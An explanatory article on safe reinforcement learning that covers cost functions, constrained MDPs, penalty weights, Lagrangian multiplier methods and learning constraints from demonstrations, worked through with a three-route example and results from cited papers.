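# Penalising known costs and learning safety from demonstrations when costs are unobserved

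## What a cost function is, and what it means for it to be known or unobserved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, its position and speed), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Designers use the reward to describe the task. For a car, they might give a large reward for arriving and subtract a little for each minute lost. The reward rarely covers everything that people care about, so an agent trained on it alone may do damage while completing the task.

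Designers can express the damage as a separate number, called a cost, and either subtract it from the reward or keep it below a limit. Alternatively, the agent can learn from recordings of people who were already avoiding the damage. Which approach is possible depends mostly on what anyone knows about the cost, and "knowing the cost" can mean several things.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, usually written π, is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states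 and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, and so on, beginning with the starting state s₀.

The discounted return of a trajectory is r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) and so on to the end. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the world and the policy may be random, the return can vary from run to run, so the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many runs.

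A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by an expert, usually a person. It does not include the expert's reasons for those actions.

### Costs and budgets

A cost function c(s, a) gives a number for the harm or risk of taking action a in state s, and it stays separate from the reward. Often it is no more than an alarm, with the value 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. Adding a cost to an MDP produces a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an ordinary MDP with three extra items: a cost function, a discount factor for the cost, and a threshold. The threshold is the cost budget, d. If reward and cost share one discount factor, the problem is:

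maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy π produces. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget.

Keeping two sums lets a designer state a limit in units of harm, such as one collision in so many trips, without first deciding how many minutes of travel a collision is worth. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, in which an agent must try things out without causing accidents, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement, which introduced the accompanying test environments, acknowledged that the field had no universal consensus on the right formalism.

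If costs are never negative, a budget d of 0 gives a hard constraint, so every trajectory the policy can produce must have zero cost. A positive d gives a soft constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint permits even a state whose cost is far above the budget, as long as the probability of reaching it is small enough.

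A limit on an average is also weaker than it may sound. Suppose a policy crosses no hazards in 99 runs out of 100 and ten hazards in the remaining run. Its expected number of crossings is 0.1. A policy that crosses one hazard in every tenth run has the same expected number, so a budget on that number treats the two alike, even though the second policy is ten times as likely to cross a hazard at all. The probability of entering an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of entries, so, as Wachi and colleagues explain, researchers sometimes limit the expected number as a cautious substitute for limiting the probability. This also rules out policies that would have met the limit on probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on expected cost imply a limit on the probability of leaving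 the safe set, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

### Three routes

In a small example, an agent has to travel from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal by one of three routes.

| Route | Return | Total cost | What lies on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 1 | a hazard |
| L | 6 | 0 | no hazard |
| R | 2 | 1 | another hazard, elsewhere |

S is the short route, L is longer, and R is slower still. The returns include only the task reward and are already discounted.

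A designer who knows the costs can see the whole table. An agent that considers only reward would choose S, but the designer can see that S gets its extra return by crossing a hazard, and that L is the best route with zero cost. The designer can also see the hazard on R. It hardly matters at present, because no agent seeking reward would choose a return of 2, but it would matter if the road were widened and R became the fastest route. The designer still has to turn the cost column into an instruction, either by setting a budget or by subtracting a penalty large enough to make S unattractive.

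### What can be known, and what can be missing

Three separate pieces of information about a cost may be present or absent: its formula, its value at each step, and the budget.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit if it has a closed-form expression that a program can check numerically. It calls a constraint implicit if the system is too complex for an accurate expression of this kind, so someone must train a function to do the checking.

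Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give an example of explicit constraints. A cart runs along a track with a pole balanced on it, and an obstacle hangs above the track. To reach its target, the cart must let the pole tilt so that it fits under the obstacle. For safety, the pole's angle must stay below a maximum, its distance from the obstacle must stay above zero, and the cart must stay between the ends of the track. Each requirement is an inequality in quantities the agent can observe, and has its own cost of 1 if violated and 0 otherwise. A programmer can use these formulas to work out the cost of any state, including states no agent has visited.

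A learner can also receive the cost without the formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats as standard a setup in which the agent acts and the environment returns a reward and a cost at each step. The cost might come from a formula inside a simulator or from a bump sensor on a robot. This signal gives the agent less than the formula would, because the agent has to take S to find out about the hazard on S, and R to find out about the hazard on R, so learning is itself a source of harm. The cost still counts as known in both arrangements, whether the designers have the formula or the learner receives the value at each step of training.

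The budget has to be chosen separately, because a formula or sensor reading doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Berducci and Grosu leave that choice to the user. It is fairly easy in their set-up because an episode ends at the first violation. The total cost of a run is therefore 0 or 1, apart from discounting, and the budget is roughly a tolerated probability of failure. The budget can also be known when the cost function isn't. For example, a bus company may be quite sure that its tolerance for frightening passengers is zero but not know how to write "frightening" as a function of speed and braking.

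Li and colleagues study a case between a known cost and an unobserved one. Neither the cost function nor the threshold is available, but people compare pairs of trajectories and label each whole trajectory safe or unsafe. The learner fits a cost function to these judgements. It can set the threshold to 0 without loss of generality, because the fitted costs can shift to compensate. A whole-trajectory label doesn't show which step was at fault. Comparisons alone are also not enough to enforce a budget, because two cost functions can rank all trajectories the same way and still give different averages, and the CMDP constraint is on the average. Real costs tend to have a long tail of very bad runs, since one collision often leads to another. Li and colleagues find that fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of comparisons, tends to produce a symmetrical spread of costs instead.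 This underestimates the average cost, so an unsafe policy can be classed as safe.

When the cost is unobserved, the learner has even less information. The cost influenced what the demonstrator did, but the learner's data doesn't record it, either at each step or as a label on the whole demonstration. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies this setting. The learner has safe demonstrations and observes the task reward, but it sees no costs and has no description of the constraints. People may still have some grasp of an unobserved cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros stress that constraints are often part of an expert's skill, which the expert can use but not spell out. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the proper gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows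 in bad weather at high speed. Drivers keep to this gap without being able to write down the function.

If the cost is unobserved, the budget generally is too, so researchers tend to assume one. Liu and colleagues report that in environments without randomness, methods for inferring constraints often set the budget to zero, which assumes that the expert never broke the rules.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

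The term "reward shaping" refers both to safety penalties, which are meant to change the agent's best policy, and to a different technique meant to leave that policy unchanged.

The older problem was slow learning. An agent whose only reward lies at the end of a long task may wander for a very long time before finding it, so designers add small rewards along the way. These can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal; a plausible extra reward led it to ride in a loop, collecting that reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with high values for promising states. For a move from state s to state s', the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

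F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The proof adds up the discounted extra reward along the agent's path. Over two steps the sum is [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]. The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel and leave γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). Later steps cancel in the same way, so after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task without end, the first term goes to zero if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy is unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes the same point by noting that no cycle through a sequence of states brings a net gain from the shaping.

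Wiewiora also proved that, for a common family of learning algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. These algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. A learner that starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values and receives no shaping reward makes exactly the same updates, from the same experience, as a learner that receives the shaping reward. The shaping therefore gives the learner a head start but no new information about what its goal should be.

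Conversely, according to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any added reward on transitions that is not a difference of potentials may produce a policy that is suboptimal for the original task, unless one assumes more about the MDP. This is a risk when the added reward is meant to speed up learning, but a safety penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal. Because S, L and R share a starting point, a potential-based term would change their returns by the same amount, and S would stay four ahead of L whatever potential the designer chose. A penalty for crossing a hazard lowers the return of S but not of L.

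Papadopoulos and Vouros use the term in the penalty sense when they distinguish their method from reward-shaping approaches, "where cost functions are assumed to be known". Berducci and Grosu use both devices in one paper. Their potential covers reaching the target and a comfort requirement that the pole stay near upright where possible. It leaves out the safety requirements, which the CMDP handles as constraints, so the shaping does not change the best policy. Comfort therefore helps guide learning but does not affect which final policy is best. For training under the safety requirements, they consider, among other options, what they call a pessimistic reward, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a large penalty at every step. This penalty deliberately changes the best policy.

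### Inferring rewards and constraints from behaviour

Without a known cost, the learner has nothing to subtract and has to start from demonstrations. It could copy them by training a function that maps each recorded state to the action the expert took there. But as Liu and colleagues describe, a small error takes the learner away from the expert's path, and the errors then build up. The support of the demonstrations, meaning the states and actions they cover, is also usually a small part of what the learner may meet. This is one reason to try to recover what the expert was aiming at.

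Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations of a policy and infers a reward under which that policy would be a good one. The learner can then train on the inferred reward and act in places the expert never visited. However, many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. By the shaping theorem, adding any potential-based term to a reward also leaves its optimal policies unchanged, so no amount of optimal behaviour can show whether the term is there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. It also discusses ways of narrowing the choice of reward, such as combining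 behaviour from several tasks.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraints that explain demonstrated behaviour, usually with the task reward given. It assumes that the expert was solving a CMDP and that the learner knows everything about that CMDP except its costs and perhaps its budget. Liu and colleagues present the known reward as a deliberate simplification, since otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same demonstrations. Typically the learner alternates between finding the best policy under its current guess at the constraints and revising that guess, until its policy reproduces the demonstrations. Even with the reward known, different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Forbidding everything outside the support of the demonstrations fits them perfectly but is usually far too strict, so many methods look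 for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains them. Papadopoulos and Vouros also classify their work as ICRL, although they learn a policy and an estimate of how safe each state is without trying to recover the constraints.

Suppose an observer watches an expert travel from the start to the goal in the three-route example. The observer knows that the routes return 10, 6 and 2, but has never seen the cost column. The expert takes L every time, which reward alone does not explain, because S returns 10. If the expert knows about S and cares about the return, something on S must be off limits. The observer cannot tell how bad it is, since a cost of 1 and a cost of 100 would both keep a careful expert away. The observer also cannot tell how much risk the expert would have tolerated.

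This observer can infer less from the expert's avoidance of route R, because an expert who was free to take R would not have taken it either, since L has a higher return. If the expert always picks the best permitted route, the recordings would be the same with or without the hazard on R. The observer could detect the hazard only if the expert sometimes took a poorer route. Over enough trips, such an expert should take R now and then, so its complete absence from the recordings would start to suggest that the expert was avoiding it deliberately. Much of the work on ICRL assumes experts of this kind, partly because people do not always choose the best option. An observer who does not know the returns either can infer even less, because the expert's avoidance of S is then no more surprising than the avoidance of R.

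## A fixed penalty on a known cost

Designers who know the cost can subtract it from the reward. They choose a penalty weight λ before training begins, and the agent then learns from the shaped reward

r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The weight works as an exchange rate. At λ = 3, the agent should accept one unit of harm whenever it brings more than three units of reward.

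In the three-route example, the shaped returns are 10 − λ for S, 6 for L and 2 − λ for R. L overtakes S once λ exceeds 4, and R never comes first. This threshold is the extra return of S over L divided by its extra cost, so it depends on the shortcut's appeal as well as its harm. If the designer sets λ to 5 and the road on R is then widened so that its return rises to 13, the shaped return of R becomes 8. This beats L, so the agent drives through the hazard on R. A weight of 5 is no longer enough, even though the hazard is just as harmful as before. The same problem arises when setting a collision penalty for a driving agent, which has far more routes to check.

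### How large the penalty must be

A designer who cannot list every route needs a penalty large enough for any rewards the task might offer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives one for tasks in which an engineer can say which states count as safety violations, such as a robot having fallen over.

A violation may become unavoidable some time before it happens. For example, a car may be so fast and so close to a pedestrian that braking can no longer prevent a collision. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The derivation requires only a number H such that, from any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H steps whatever the agent does. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to come to a complete stop. The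 engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing exactly how the system moves.

Thomas and colleagues then change what happens after a violation. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step, much as in Berducci and Grosu's pessimistic reward. To find a sufficient C, they compare the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. Let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which adds up to

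[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, and even the lowest reward at every step gives it r_min / (1 − γ). The unsafe action is always worse if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 1.73 if H is 100. These numbers look small because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever. At this discount factor, that is equivalent to a single penalty of 100C on entering an unsafe state, or about 11 and 173. The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting shrinks a distant penalty while leaving the rewards before it almost intact. At H = 1,000, C must exceed 23,000.

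The guarantee covers the best policy in a world without randomness, and it depends on the engineer's list of unsafe states being complete. A dangerous state missing from the list carries no penalty, however large C is. An agent in training doesn't have the best policy yet and has to learn how the world responds to its actions. For this case, Thomas and colleagues proved a second result, about an agent whose learned model predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set, then any action whose score reaches r_min / (1 − γ) is safe. Judging by the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so the algorithm they tested averages over several models instead and lacks this guarantee.

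Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on four simulated robots, Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, which earn reward for moving forward. A violation meant falling over or, for Cheetah, touching the ground with its head, and it ended the episode. The algorithm planned 10 steps ahead and recalculated C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Over five runs per method, it matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning methods that do not use a model of the world, with a fraction of their violations. Some of that advantage may come from the model rather than the penalty. In a cleaner comparison, the same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but committed more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

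Randomness complicates the argument because even a sensible action may sometimes end badly, so a larger C lowers its value too. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that counts an action as safe if the agent can then keep the probability of ever failing below some level p. They assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. They derive a lower bound on C that requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, but they note that q cannot exceed p. Under that limit, no value of C can satisfy their inequality for rewards between 0 and 1. To work, the extension would need a clear gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions, and they did not test it.

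Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, handle randomness by defining a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever that minimum is. Their penalty is the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of an episode, then divided by controllability, which is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the probability of a safe ending. Controllability equals 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. If the safer of two actions lowers the probability of an accident by only one percentage point, the penalty has to be about a hundred times the reward at stake before the agent will prefer the safer action.

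Controllability and expected duration are hard to measure, so the algorithm by Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates the agent has formed so far. They tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random action replaced one in four of the agent's actions. Small penalties let the agent enter the lava, and large ones lengthened training. A designer who responds to uncertainty by choosing a very large penalty therefore makes training longer.

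### Penalising predicted risk

All these schemes penalise the agent when it reaches an unsafe state, possibly long after the mistake that led there. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, penalise the agent earlier. They train a classifier to tell state–action pairs on trajectories that ended in a violation from pairs drawn from all trajectories. They use its output to calculate pₜ, the estimated probability that the action at step t leads to an unsafe state, and the agent learns from the reward rₜ − λpₜ. They also stop a training run early once the predicted risk passes a threshold η, set at 0.9.

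To bound λ, they require that the best penalised return on an unsafe trajectory of length H be lower than the worst return on a safe trajectory of the same length. They assume that predicted risk rises in a straight line from its starting value p₀ to 1 at the moment of failure. It then crosses the threshold after T steps, where T is H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) rounded down. Ignoring the penalties before step T and counting at least λη for each step after it, they obtain

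λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)].

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and no risk at the start, λ must exceed about 11.6 for a trajectory of 10 steps and 18.2 for one of 100. These figures are not directly comparable with C. Here H is the length of the whole failed run, whereas Thomas and colleagues count only the steps after failure has become inevitable. Also, λ applies for a few steps before the failure, while C applies at every step after it, forever.

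The linear rise in risk is a simplification that would not hold for a car skidding on ice. The derivation also treats safe trajectories as free of penalty, which is true only if the classifier never raises a false alarm. If it does, a larger λ also pushes the agent away from harmless actions. This error cannot arise when an engineer has listed the unsafe states correctly. But by predicting risk, the agent can recognise danger in states it has not visited.

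Zhang and Guo ran their method three times on each of the same four robots. It did slightly worse than the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid, and it does not need a model of the world. Both methods did far better than two others that adjust the penalty weight automatically to meet a cost budget. Zhang and Guo also raise λ during training when a failed run of a new length increases their bound, but they do this to keep the penalty large enough to rule out failure, not to meet a budget.

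### A budget that no weight can meet

So far the aim has been to avoid the cost altogether, or as far as chance allows. Now suppose the designer of the three-route example sets a budget of 0.5, so that the agent may cross a hazard on up to half of its trips. If the agent takes S with probability x and L otherwise, its expected return is 6 + 4x and its expected cost is x. The best policy within the budget has x = 0.5, for an expected return of 8.

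With a penalty weight λ, the agent instead maximises 6 + (4 − λ)x. This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat.

| Penalty weight | Best policy for the shaped reward | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | always S | 10 | 1 |
| exactly 4 | any mixture of S and L | 6 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| above 4 | always L | 6 | 0 |

No penalty weight makes the equal mixture the only optimal policy. With a weight just below 4, the agent uses twice its budget. With a weight just above 4, it uses none and gives up 2 units of return. At exactly 4, the equal mixture ties with every other mixture, including "always S", so the learning algorithm may produce any of them.

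*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed penalty with the right weight would solve the problem. Adding a fixed penalty to the reward gives an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic best policy. But the best policies for a CMDP may all be random, except when the budget is close to the lowest or highest possible cost and one of the two objectives dominates.

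*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with no hazards. A patrolling agent moves among three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer ones and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. It can pass between the outer regions only through the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each step solves the problem. A fixed-reward version replaces the requirements with a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and fixed rewards for steps in the outer regions. If both outer rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most the map allows, which leaves too little time to spend a third in each outer region. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the outer region with the higher reward. If both equal 1, every policy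 scores the same.

This is consistent with the theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which concerns the value of the best policy. If the designer credits the agent with λ times the budget, then at λ = 4 every mixture of S and L scores 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 8, which is the return of the best policy within the budget. The weight of 4 therefore gives the right value without identifying the policy that achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that the best policies for the constrained problem are always among the best for the correctly weighted one, but many other policies may score equally well on the weighted problem.

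Adding routes sometimes removes the difficulty. Suppose a fourth route M has a cost of 0.5 and a return of 8.5. It beats both S and L for any λ between 3 and 5, so a fixed weight can select it. If M returns only 7.5, it needs a λ above 5 to beat S and below 3 to beat L, so no fixed weight can select it. This doesn't hurt an agent that may randomise, because mixing S and L returns 8 at the same cost, but an agent that must commit to a single route would want M.

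Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a continuous version of this gap to argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some ε between 0 and 1. Cosine falls and sine rises over this interval, so the answer is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. A fixed penalty c changes the objective to cos x + c sin x. This function curves downwards everywhere on the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends, where it equals 1 (at x = 0) or c (at x = π/2). For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No value of c gives the correct answer, so this failure is more severe than the one with S and L.

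Ramirez and colleagues also prove that a fixed penalty can work if the objective and the constraints are convex, meaning roughly that their graphs curve upwards or are straight. In that case, there is a weight at which the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective. If the objective is strictly convex, the constrained solution is the only minimiser. Neural networks rarely satisfy these conditions, and even where they hold, someone still has to find the weight.

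### The expense of tuning and the softening of limits

A penalty weight does not directly set a limit on the cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* observes that no simple relation connects the weight to the result, so finding a suitable weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

Ramirez and colleagues measured this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, in which at most 50% of the connections were meant to be active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then searched between the two weights, each time trying a value near the middle of the range (on a logarithmic scale) and discarding half the range. After seven full training runs, they reached a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active. This was slightly over the limit but within their tolerance of one percentage point.

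In a second task, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100 came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. A method that adjusted the weight during training met the target with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight. The experiment is evidence that tuning takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that tuning must fail.

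Their remaining objection is that a fixed penalty, however easy it is to tune, makes developers less accountable. An auditor can check whether a language model meets a constraint such as "no unsafe responses", and anyone who relaxes the constraint has to change the stated limit. Under a fixed penalty, a developer can relax the same requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. The model may then give a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody decided that this was acceptable.

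Ramirez and colleagues think penalties still suit preferences that can be traded against other goals, such as a mild wish for smoother driving, and they accept that a tuned penalty is often an adequate baseline. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model may satisfy a limit on its training data but break it elsewhere. Models trained with penalties can also behave worse outside their training data.

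### When a fixed penalty is enough

The case for fixed penalties is much stronger when no violation is acceptable. With a budget of 0 in the three-route example, every λ above 4 gives the right answer. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for systems without randomness. It assumes that failure comes within a bounded time from any state where the agent cannot avoid it for ever. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy for the penalised task then avoids failure from all the other states and earns the highest return that any safe policy can.

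Larger penalties keep both properties. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising it does not change how safe policies compare with one another. The problem is in effect an ordinary MDP without the dangerous moves, so the agent has no need to randomise. Massiani and colleagues show that this fails once the budget allows some risk, using an example that produces the same ties as S and L.

They also show that the penalty needed depends on the choice of reward. In a simulation, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it received a reward only for settling at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough, because failure brought no reward. When it was rewarded for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, since the satellite could collect reward while passing through at high speed. A reward that instead discouraged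 high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because avoiding a crash now meant losing some reward. Designers can therefore reduce the penalty they need by not rewarding progress on the way to an accident. They can also apply the penalty at the first sign that an accident is unavoidable, which counters the effect of discounting.

This result answers part of the case made by Ramirez and colleagues. In their mathematical example and both of their experiments, the best solution lies at a limit between the extremes, which is hard to reach with a fixed penalty. When the limit is zero and the agent can meet it, any large enough penalty works in theory, although in practice a very large one slows learning.

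The theorem does not cover an agent that can never rule out failure. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would harm performance in that case, and they suggest a limit on risk instead. They also leave open whether the result holds when a neural network estimates the values of states, because adjusting the estimate for a dangerous state can then change the estimates for safe ones.

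Changing the size of the penalty also cannot correct a mistake about which states are unsafe. If the designer in the three-route example overlooks the hazard on S, then S has a recorded cost of 0 and a shaped return of 10 at every λ. If the designer instead records the hazard on S but wrongly marks one on L too, every route carries the same penalty and the agent again chooses S, however large λ is.

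## A penalty that adjusts to a cost budget

Designers who know how much harm they will tolerate, but not what penalty weight would keep the agent within that limit, can let the training process set the weight. They fix a budget d, and the learning algorithm raises the weight while the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it while the agent is under it. Researchers call a weight adjusted this way a Lagrange multiplier, after a standard technique for maximising one quantity under a limit on another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for violating the constraint.

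### How the weight changes

Training repeats a short cycle. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes and records the average total cost, J. The algorithm then updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)).

Here η is a step size, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward harm. Finally, the algorithm uses the new λ to improve the policy a little on the shaped reward r − λc, and the cycle repeats. This last step often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in one update. The combination is called PPO-Lagrangian.

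No fixed weight solved the three-route example with a budget of 0.5. Let x again be the probability of taking S rather than L, which is also the expected cost. Raising x improves the penalised objective when λ is below 4 and worsens it when λ is above 4. Suppose η is 2 and each policy update adds 0.2 × (4 − λ) to x, keeping x between 0 and 1. Training starts with λ = 3 and an agent that always takes S.

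| Update | Measured cost | Excess over budget | New λ | New probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 5.56 | 0.17 |

After the third update the agent is almost exactly on budget, but it does not stay there. Because it exceeded its budget earlier, λ has risen to 5.6. S is worth taking only when λ is below 4, so after the fifth update the agent no longer takes S at all. λ falls below 4 at the sixth update and keeps falling, to about 2.4 at the eighth, because the agent is still under budget. By the tenth update the agent always takes S again, and a similar cycle follows.

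The weight oscillates because it is a running total of past excesses. It is near its highest when the cost falls back to the budget, and near its lowest when the cost rises back to it. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, describe the same problem with multipliers in general: the agent may satisfy a constraint long before the multiplier has fallen enough to stop restricting it. They add that the method can be very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

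### The average policy and the last policy

As long as λ stays above zero, each update changes it by η times the excess, so the excesses over many updates add up to the total change in λ divided by η. If λ also stays within a fixed range, that sum is bounded, and the average excess shrinks towards zero as training continues.

In the example, λ is 4 after the first update and about 4.21 after the eleventh. The ten policies measured in between therefore exceeded the budget by about 0.105 in total, and their average cost is 0.51. An agent that picked one of these ten policies at random before each trip would come close to the budget and earn an average of 8.04, compared with 8 for the best policy within the budget. But the individual policies' costs range from 0 to 1. A designer who stops after the tenth update and deploys the latest policy gets an agent that always takes S, which costs twice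 the budget.

Theoretical results usually assume that the policy learns much faster than λ changes. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 proof by Borkar that λ then converges to its best value. In the three-route example, this would not be enough to produce the right policy, because an agent that fully adapted to each new λ would switch between always choosing S and always choosing L.

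Xu and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their algorithm estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy only to raise the reward; otherwise, it updates the policy only to lower the cost. It then returns a policy chosen at random from those that passed the check. Xu and colleagues prove that both the shortfall in return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. The random choice matters to the proof because the last policy might have failed the check.

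Another remedy keeps the multiplier but makes it react sooner. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adjusts it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. The integral part is the running total. The proportional part adds a multiple of the current excess, so the penalty falls as soon as the cost does, and the derivative part raises the penalty while the cost is rising. The proportional and derivative parts each add a number to tune. If the three-route agent also adds twice the current excess to λ at each update, its probability of taking S never falls below 0.33, and from the seventh update on it stays within 0.05 of the budget.

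A large multiplier can also make learning unstable by forcing big changes to the policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the balance between reward and cost but limits the size of each step. It also replaces PID with another controller and claims, based on five runs per method, that this controller is stable without retuning for each task.

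Many versions estimate the cost instead of measuring it from complete episodes. In the form *SGPC* (2026) describes, a second value function estimates the future cost of each action, and the algorithm uses that estimate to update both the policy and λ. The agent can then learn from stored experience, but if the estimate is too low, λ will fall even while the agent exceeds its cost budget.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

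Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Safety Gym, a family of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in November 2019. In each environment, a robot has to complete a task in a cluttered space, and the layout changes at random at the start of every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a safe path. The three robots are Point, which turns and moves forwards or backwards on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The tasks are to reach a marked goal, press a highlighted button, or push a box to a goal. Each time the robot completes a goal, it gets a new one, until the episode ends.

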